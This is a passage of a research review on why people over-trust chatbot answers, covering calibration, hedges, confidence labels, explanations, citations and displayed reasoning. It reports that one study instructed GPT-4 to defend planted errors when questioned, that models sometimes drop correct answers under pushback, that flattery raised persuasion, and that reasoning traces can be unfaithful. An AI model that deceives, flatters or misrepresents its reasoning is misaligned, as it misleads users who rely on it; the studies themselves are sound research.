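Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of cases. This is an uncertain estimate of how often people verify answers, because it misses those who looked something up without mentioning it in the conversation and includes those who only asked the chatbot for confirmation.

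When a chatbot suggested verifying its answer, the odds that the user would check or challenge it rather than accept it were about 20% higher. The odds of a challenge were roughly twice as high when the chatbot refused at least part of a request, while the odds of checking were only 10% higher when it expressed uncertainty. These are associations, and a chatbot may express uncertainty mainly about difficult questions, which users would examine more closely anyway.

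The task predicted whether users would check or challenge a response better than the wording did, though still poorly. Checking and challenging were also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth did one or the other in at least 71% of those exchanges. This group included 14% of conversations about technical help and 5% of those about writing, probably because users find out immediately when a program crashes but get no such feedback about a false sentence in an essay.

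### Whether checking finds the error

The conversation records do not identify wrong answers, so they cannot show whether users' doubts were justified. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors to find out. Their 77 participants worked with GPT-4 on three tasks: ranking items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The article summary contained 11 planted errors and the travel advice 20. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and measured how much the errors affected each participant's final work.

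In the trip-planning task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and hardly edited the text. Those who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. They were also more likely to begin by reading the task carefully, and some said they had formed their own ideas before using the chatbot. These habits may not have caused the better results, since people who know more about a subject can form their own ideas about it more easily.

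Nine people in the ranking task had doubts and paused to ask the chatbot a further question, but then accepted its wrong ranking. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to justify its errors when participants asked about them, so this check could not succeed. Ordinary chatbots sometimes correct themselves when users object, but Liu and colleagues cite research in which models also abandoned correct answers. Users therefore can't reliably judge an answer by whether the chatbot keeps or changes it when questioned.

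Thinking for longer may help somewhat. In *Interrupting the Chain*, people were right about whether a text was true in 74% of judgements that took more than 34 seconds and in 67% of faster ones. However, people may have spent longer on texts about subjects they knew. Detection of false news also fell from 71% in a participant's first ten judgements to 61% in the 21st to 30th, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. But the average participant made fewer than five judgements, so the later figure comes from the few who continued, and they may have differed from the rest.

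### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject

None of these studies used tests of AI literacy and subject knowledge to compare the two on the same false answers. The experiment with nursing charts comes closest. In it, skill at reading charts mattered somewhat more than AI literacy, but the researchers did not count how many of the chatbot's errors each student caught.

The persuasion experiments suggest that general expertise is not enough to protect people from persuasion. People who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability higher did better on the initial questions in those fields but were just as easy to persuade. Knowing the particular answer helped more. Jones and colleagues estimate that a language model would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer but were only 50% confident in it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference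 among people who began with a wrong answer. But confidence is a risky guide to whether an answer is right, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Enjoying effortful thinking also seemed to protect students. For each standard deviation higher they scored on a questionnaire about it, the adviser persuaded them about four percentage points less often. Persuasion succeeded more often in conversations that included flattery early on.

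The evidence is contradictory on whether people who are more familiar with fake news are better at judging if news is true. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were more familiar with it judged the truth of news texts more accurately (r = .29). *Interrupting the Chain*, which drew on the same website, found that such people were more suspicious of texts but hardly more accurate, with correlations below .12. The first result deserves less weight because the paper's figures conflict. *Can Humans Tell?* states that each of 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but it reports only 2,318.

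AI literacy can still help people know what to check. An engineer who knows that language models invent court cases can look up every case a chatbot cites and find out in a minute if one does not exist. But if a case is real and the chatbot has misstated what the judges decided, she needs legal knowledge, or a lawyer, to notice the error.

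## What chatbots leave unsaid about their own reliability

Readers who cannot tell which statements in an answer are false might still avoid overconfidence if the chatbot showed them which ones were doubtful. If a chatbot answers that a bridge opened in 1931, its developer could make it more transparent by having it add:

- a general warning that appears under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes"
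- a statement of how uncertain this answer is, in words ("I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1931") or as a number ("60% confident")
- a mark on the doubtful claim, such as red shading behind the year

A general warning is the easiest form to provide because it never changes, but that also means it cannot show readers which answers to doubt. The other two forms require an estimate of how likely each answer or claim is to be right. Chatbots seldom include one, and the estimates they give on request can be useless. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one study in which models tended to give decisive answers with little hedging, and another in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

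### Model probabilities and readers' confidence

Language models contain better estimates of their own reliability than readers get from their answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared the probabilities inside three models with the confidence of people who read the models' answers. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all much weaker than current ones.

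For multiple-choice questions, the researchers looked up the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D as its next token. If C had the highest probability, at 46%, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. The 122 participants read the questions and explanations without seeing the probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

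The study measures calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence. For each group, it takes the gap between average confidence and the percentage of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. User B in the earlier example rated his seven right answers at 95%, a gap of 5 points, and his three wrong answers at 85%, a gap of 85 points. His calibration error is (7 × 5 + 3 × 85) ÷ 10 = 29 points. For discrimination, the study uses the pair measure described earlier.

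| Model | Calibration error of its probabilities | Calibration error of readers | Pairs in the correct order, by its probabilities | Pairs in the correct order, by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 78% | 59% |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities separated them fairly well, so the explanations left out much of the useful information in those probabilities. With GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, readers' calibration was poor mainly because they were too confident. With GPT-4o mini, their calibration was almost as good as the model's, but they were no better at spotting wrong answers.

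The amount of overconfidence partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They included unusually many hard ones to cover all levels of model confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from, so readers who expected its usual performance would have overestimated it. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's probabilities distinguished them much better on the same questions.

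Readers who thought they knew a subject well did not judge the answers noticeably better. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right put 60% of pairs in the correct order, and the others 58%. Both groups had a calibration error of about 29 points.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the text does not reflect the probabilities. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which teaches models to write convincingly. A model also continues from the text it has already written, so once it has stated an answer, the most likely continuation is an argument for that answer. The study did not test either idea.

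### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations that 179 people read. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

People can understand a hedge when a chatbot includes one. Readers were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". This fits with *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), in which 94 people translated 14 such phrases into probabilities and generally gave stronger phrases higher numbers.

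Longer explanations also made readers more confident in both right and wrong answers, but did not help them tell the two apart. Given pairs of one right and one wrong answer, readers put 54% in the correct order when they saw long explanations and 57% when they saw only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's probability, so "I am sure" could introduce an answer with a low probability. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the probability, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" answers with probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" answers between 65% and 75%, and "sure" answers above 75%.

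Readers' judgments were better in this selection. Their calibration error was 15.0 points for GPT-3.5, 22.5 for PaLM 2 and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini, all lower than with the default explanations. They ordered 69%, 65% and 69% of pairs correctly, which closed roughly a third to two thirds of the gap between readers and models.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings. When they averaged over all the cut-off points they tried for GPT-3.5, readers put 65% of pairs in the correct order and had a calibration error of 20 points, which is still better than with the default explanations. Another experiment, in which the models rewrote their explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results. No participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its probabilities throughout, so it remains unknown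 how people would react to one over time.

Matched wording did not help participants answer the questions correctly. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but usually did not know a better one. When they chose differently, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

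### Hedges and checking

A chatbot's stated uncertainty can improve people's answers when they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine in September 2023 and let them use any resources. Three groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In one group, half of these answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

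| Group | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with general hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges reduced overreliance on wrong answers without making people reject more of the right ones. The overall improvement was statistically significant for first-person hedges but not for general ones. Even with hedges, people who used the AI did much worse on the questions it got wrong than people who had no AI.

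The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was false. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, 34% of final answers to hedged questions drew on the person's own internet search, compared with 23% for the others. On wrong answers that had no hedge, this group also did better than the group that saw no hedges (44% against 33%), so the hedges may have made people more careful in general.

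First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. People's confidence in their own final answers was between 4.2 and 4.3 in every group, although their accuracy ranged from 64% to 74%. The hedges made people more accurate but no less sure of their own answers, so their confidence was more justified.

### Confidence labels

Developers can also put the estimate next to the answer, as a label or a percentage. Warren and colleagues tested these factuality indicators in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about whether sources agreed. Others had only source icons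 or no indicator. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random.

People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. Readers also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, at 3.77 and 3.62, although the wrong ones included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times too high.

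Correct labels would have helped only slightly. Because the two effects added up, giving every right answer high confidence and every wrong one low confidence would have raised the difference between them from about 0.15 to 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Participants may have reacted weakly to the labels because each person saw only one answer and couldn't compare its label with others. Steyvers and colleagues showed each person 40 answers with different wording, which made a change from "sure" to "not sure" easy to notice.

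People also disagree about what such labels mean. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some understood a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. But even if an "85% confident" label were accurate, about one in seven answers with that label would be wrong.

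### Marks on doubtful words

A single score for a long answer does not show which part may be wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) therefore compared more and less detailed ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group saw a bar with a score for the whole answer, a second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, a third saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no sign of uncertainty.

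Shading used to show uncertainty made people trust the answers more. They agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% in the group that saw no sign of uncertainty. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong.

One likely reason is that the shading showed how probable each word was, not how likely the claim was to be true. A model may split its probability between "opened" and "was inaugurated" when either would be correct, and it may give a high probability to every word of a popular myth. Readers who did not know this could have taken unshaded words as confirmed.

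The score for the whole answer and the diagram did not change agreement significantly, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with the score and 3.96 with the diagram. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and did not differ significantly between the groups. The diagram also discouraged checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no sign of uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues used ordinary uncertainty estimates, which often rate wrong answers as too certain, so more accurate marks might have worked better.

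### Warnings about AI in general

Most chatbots rely on a short general warning. Zhou and colleagues, who had found that people with less understanding of language models trusted them more, tested whether a fuller warning would work better. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" below some example conversations. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards came in four versions, which covered either the general risks of language models or those specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the technology causes them.

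All participants then saw the same five health conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5.2. Afterwards they rated their trust in chatbots for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them.

People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less than those who had not (2.73 compared with 3.13 out of 5), a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (d = −0.26). Explaining how the technology causes the risks did not make a significant difference. The cards did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, which averaged 3.85 among those who had read them and 3.97 among the others.

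The effects depended on AI literacy test scores. The figures below are estimates from the published coefficients, assuming that each additional right answer changed the effect by the same amount.

| Literacy questions answered correctly | Effect of the cards on trust | Effect on confidence in deciding when to rely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 points | −0.6 points |
| 1 | −0.4 points | −0.2 points |
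| 2 | −0.1 points | +0.3 points |

The cards thus lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI, and raised people's confidence in their decisions only if they knew more about it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a lack of transparency affects the two groups differently. However, the literacy score rests on only two questions from the GLAT test described earlier, one about what a language model is and the other about how to treat the information it gives. If each has four options, someone who knows nothing has a 44% chance of guessing at least one correctly. The evidence for the effect on trust (p = .033) is also weaker than for the effect on confidence (p = .001). The researchers tested at least ten such relationships, so a result as strong as the one for trust could easily arise by chance.

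Because participants did not judge answers of known accuracy, it is also unclear whether the changes were improvements. The fall in trust could have corrected overconfidence or created underconfidence. People with higher scores became more confident in their ability to judge when a chatbot is reliable, but if that ability did not improve, the cards gave them a new form of overconfidence.

Participants' comments suggest that many learned to be cautious but not how to act on that caution. They often wrote that people should verify important information, but rarely said what they would check or how. Some doubted the examples, and one wrote that the AI "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". Warnings based on older models' mistakes may become less credible as chatbots improve.

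### Does disclosure lower trust in right answers too?

A common objection to warnings and hedges is that they make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people, who answered two difficult law-school logic problems and estimated how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with its uncertain words highlighted, and some as hints that did not state the answer.

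These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people ignore good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people follow advice when it was better than their own answer and ignore it when it was worse, and only on the logic problems. This is possibly because people can reread an argument to look for flaws but have no comparable way to check a guess about hidden beans. Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence tended to rise more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after the right one.

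How much the objection matters depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a general hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the answer was right. If people always reacted this way, such hedges would improve accuracy overall only when fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers were right. For first-person hedges, which lowered accuracy less when the answer was right, the limit would be about 70%.

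If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time hedged every answer, its users' accuracy would fall by about nine points, because they would lose about 10.5 points from its right answers and gain only 1.5 from its wrong ones. If it hedged only a doubtful group of answers, of which 30% were right, their accuracy on those answers would rise by about seven points. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and have wide margins of error. People might also take hedges more seriously if they saw them less often.

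The objection therefore applies most strongly to disclosure that is the same for every answer. A general warning can improve decisions if it makes people check answers and they are able to, but it becomes less useful as models improve, because more of the answers it casts doubt on are right. Wording that matches the model's probabilities largely avoids this problem because it lowers confidence mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong. Shading individual words is more detailed but does not avoid the problem, because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

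Even wording that matches the model's confidence cannot reveal errors to which the model gives a high probability. In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, even the models' own probabilities put between 22% and 25% of pairs in the wrong order. A chatbot with matched wording would therefore introduce some false answers with "I am sure", and readers might believe them more readily because other answers had been worded with doubt. To catch those errors, readers would have to check the answers against something outside the model.

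## How explanations and cited sources affect confidence in wrong answers

Chatbots seldom state how likely an answer is to be right, but they usually give reasons for it, and many also link to web pages. In experiments, links helped people reject some wrong answers, but reasons mostly made them more confident in both right and wrong answers.

### Accounts, arguments and sources

A chatbot that gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened could offer three things that people call explanations:

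- an account of how it computed the answer ("most of my training text about this bridge gave that year")
- an argument for the answer ("the bridge carried the coast road, which the county finished in 1931")
- a source, such as a link to the county archive

Only the account makes the system explainable, because the user can learn from it why the chatbot gave that answer. The argument is about the bridge, so it can help a reader understand why 1931 might be right, but it doesn't explain anything about the chatbot. With the source, the reader can check the year without relying on the chatbot.

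When chatbots explain an answer, they mostly give reasons to believe it, and users often mistake these for a description of how the chatbot produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed and interviewed 16 people using ChatGPT with GPT-4o in June 2024. Nine thought its answers explained, at least roughly, how it had reached them, often because ChatGPT went step by step or cited a source. Several of the nine had technical knowledge of language models. Others with such knowledge disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

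### Is displayed reasoning faithful?

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some chatbots display it. This text looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Such an account is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. There is more reason to think displayed reasoning is faithful than an argument written afterwards, because the model builds its answer on the text it has already written. But the model may not use that text the way a reader would expect.

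In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a step in an AI's reasoning depends on. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, two models whose reasoning is open to inspection, solve 15 simple maths problems. They then deleted single sentences from the reasoning and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They showed 80 graduates a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. The graduates chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Those with experience of AI did no better.

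In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably trace this to an earlier sentence that mentions the distance. Deleting that sentence made no difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The model may still have used the distance, which also appeared in the problem itself. The test shows that readers can't tell which sentences affect what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is irrelevant to the answer.

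*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on school maths problems in which every reasoning step can be checked exactly. On problems like those in training, right answers and valid reasoning nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on reasoning with some of its words shuffled were almost as accurate as other models, even though none of their reasoning was valid. A model can evidently benefit from writing reasoning that does not justify its answer, though commercial models may behave differently.

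Users of the leading chatbots often do not see the model's original reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them what seems to be a summary instead.

### Do explanations expose errors?

According to one argument, poor explainability causes overconfidence because users who do not know the reasons for an answer can judge it only by its wording. If they knew the reasons, the argument goes, they would notice when these were bad and become less confident in those answers.

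The argument holds only if reasons for wrong answers look worse than reasons for right ones and users notice the difference. This is doubtful, because a language model can write a plausible case for many false statements. If the reasons for wrong and right answers are equally convincing, giving them will raise users' confidence in both kinds of answer and leave users no better at telling them apart.

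In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested explanations from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be hard to judge, and half were false. ChatGPT itself judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What people saw besides the claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
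|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right about as often as people who read passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim while the passage readers took two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have scrutinized the wrong ones more.

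It is unclear how much of this effect came from the explanations, because the people who read them also saw ChatGPT's verdict of "true" or "false". Some would probably have accepted the verdict without an explanation.

Kim and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in a larger experiment in August 2024. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. Half of the responses were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included three links, in every combination of the three. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web. They then gave their own answer and rated their confidence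 in it from 1 to 7.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was right | Confidence when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| With links | 73% | 68% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 5.8 | 5.6 |

When answers were shown on their own, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

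Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer and more confident in their own, whether the answer they read was right or wrong. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Explanations without links scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that users cannot recognise a wrong answer from its explanation, at least on subjects they know little about. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations similarly raised readers' confidence.

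Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers a clue to the error. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. In the study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. Newer models probably produce fewer contradictions, so their readers would have fewer of these clues.

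### What links do, opened or unopened

When a response had no explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The difference between these effects was significant (p = .002). Links also helped people judge explanations. When a response had both links and an explanation, participants rated its justification at 5.99 if the answer was right and 5.44 if it was wrong.

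Links reduced overreliance, but they also made people more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong. Average confidence was 4.9 when Theta gave only a wrong answer. It was 5.4 when the wrong answer came with links, although more than two thirds of participants still ended up with the wrong answer.

Most participants never opened a link. Overall, participants opened links in 26% of the cases where links were available, compared with 64% in the earlier sessions, where people thought aloud in front of a researcher.

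| | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 82% | 37% |
| Had links but opened none | 75% | 24% |
| Had no links | 73% | 20% |

People who opened links may have been more careful or had more doubts to begin with, so opening links may not have caused all of this advantage. Even among these people, 63% gave the wrong answer when Theta did, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. This may be because they did not find the relevant passage.

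People can also treat a link as a sign of quality without opening it. Some participants wrote that sources made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking them. This habit would help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if a chatbot gave links more often with the right ones.

An irrelevant citation can raise a reader's trust in an answer if the reader doesn't open it. Biswas and Lin cite an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. Opening citations can lower trust. One participant observed by Kim and colleagues became less confident when some links did not work or led to pages without relevant information.

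Even a relevant source does not help readers who do not compare it with the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues studied everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. In their pilot, they gave 21 people an answer that contradicted its supporting source. Only one person noticed the contradiction, while six noticed when another answer broke a requirement stated in the task. The pilot was small, but it suggests that people check an answer against their own request more readily than against its source.

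Showing readers the text of a source removes the need to click. Si and colleagues showed people Wikipedia passages, and those who read only the passages were less misled than those who read only explanations. The passage readers were also more confident, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

### Experiments with visible reasoning

Palod and colleagues tested whether showing a model's reasoning helps people recognise wrong answers. They gave each of 125 people with a high-school education eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

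| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures do not fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers, but no more wrong ones, than people who saw only the answer, so they were somewhat better at telling the two apart. Each group had 25 people, and the main results include no significance tests, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance.

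The ratings of individual explanations fit the researchers' conclusion better, because people tended to trust answers too much when they felt they understood how the AI had reached them. When people found the full reasoning helpful for understanding this, they judged 87% of the answers to be right, although only half of all answers in the experiment were. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct, compared with 56% when they found it helpful.

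People also misjudged which text came closest to describing how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding this in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the full reasoning, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the argument after DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer.

Readers find some flaws in reasoning more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written the original reasoning, and the researchers had planted an error in some of it. Each person judged one case and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

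| Planted error | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A missing step or fact | 39% |
| A contradiction | 69% |
| An invented detail | 66% |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice and also the most common in the reasoning of the six models the researchers examined. People probably notice invented details less often in ordinary chatbot answers than participants did in this study. Participants could compare the reasoning with the picture and description, whereas someone who asks about an unfamiliar bridge has nothing to compare the answer with. The researchers also asked participants directly about errors, which chatbots usually don't do. Participants who agreed with the model's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error (r = −.29).

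The style of displayed reasoning can also affect trust. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed emotionally supportive reasoning, reasoning that stressed expertise, or no reasoning. Trust differed between these versions, so developers may be able to influence it through the style of the reasoning.

### Explanations that made people less overconfident

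Explanations can also make people less overconfident in themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with AI systems that predict a single outcome from a few facts. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the actual price. For each flat, they could rely on their own prediction or delegate to the AI without seeing its prediction.

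Half of the agents first saw graphs of how features such as living space and year of construction generally affected the AI's predictions. These agents overestimated their own performance by an average of 29.3 percentage points, compared with 43.3 for the others. They were less confident (44% compared with 54%) but not significantly more accurate. They also delegated more flats to the AI and were better at choosing which ones to keep. The average error across the agents' own predictions and the AI's was about €184,000 with the graphs and €335,000 without. Even with the graphs, the agents were too sure of themselves, because delegating every flat to the AI would have reduced the average error to about €114,000.

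In the second experiment, people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Explanations reduced overestimation from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2. They lowered confidence by 6.5 points for loans that people usually misjudged and by 3.6 points for loans they usually judged correctly, so confidence also became a better guide to whether a prediction was correct. The effect appeared mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. An estate agent who sees that the AI relies heavily on something she has ignored may realise that her own method is incomplete.

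These results do not contradict the finding that explanations make people believe wrong answers. Von Zahn and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own unaided work, not in an AI's answer. Their graphs were calculated from the prediction model and showed its general approach rather than reasons for any particular answer. Participants could not be persuaded by a wrong prediction because they had not seen one.

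A chatbot has no equally simple formula to display, but its developer could explain in general terms which kinds of task it does well. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) proposes such explanations to help people decide whether to do a task themselves or with AI. The estate agents' results make the proposal more plausible, but the experiments did not test it with a chatbot.

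### When explanations help

An explanation can help readers identify a wrong answer if it contains a flaw they can see. Readers can find a contradiction by reading carefully, but they usually need knowledge of the subject to notice a missing step or an invented fact. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the solution correctly judged 80% of answers shown without an explanation, while those who said they could not solve the problem correctly judged 47%. Adding different kinds of explanation raised the 47% to between 51% and 59%, still well below the 80% for people who said they knew the solution.

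Showing readers arguments for and against a claim can help by giving them a reason to doubt the answer. In the study by Si and colleagues, these two-sided arguments raised people's accuracy from 35% with ordinary explanations to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. If these rates held elsewhere, two-sided arguments would improve overall accuracy only when the model was right less than 60% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 71% of claims correctly with two-sided arguments, 82% with ordinary explanations, and 90% if they accepted every verdict.

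Two-sided arguments therefore make more sense for questions that a model often gets wrong. By the same calculation, Wikipedia passages work better than explanations when the model is right less than about 70% of the time. These limits are rough, because they come from groups of only 16 people and explanations from a 2023 model. A newer model's explanations might be more convincing for the right side than for the wrong one, or they might be more convincing for both.

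Sources help most when they are relevant and readers open them, but an explanation beside the links may make readers less likely to open them. In the experiment with Theta, people opened links slightly less often when there was also an explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .086). Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, so that readers see the links before they feel satisfied with the answer.

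## Effort, self-confidence and tone as further causes

A link beside an answer helps only readers who make the effort to open it. Besides effort, overconfidence may depend on how good people think they are at doing the task themselves and how friendly the chatbot sounds. Straub and colleagues did not name any of these among their three factors. Each could cause overconfidence on its own, act through one of the three factors, or change how strongly one of them acts.

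### Effort

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, almost all of whom used ChatGPT. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. One nurse, for example, had checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

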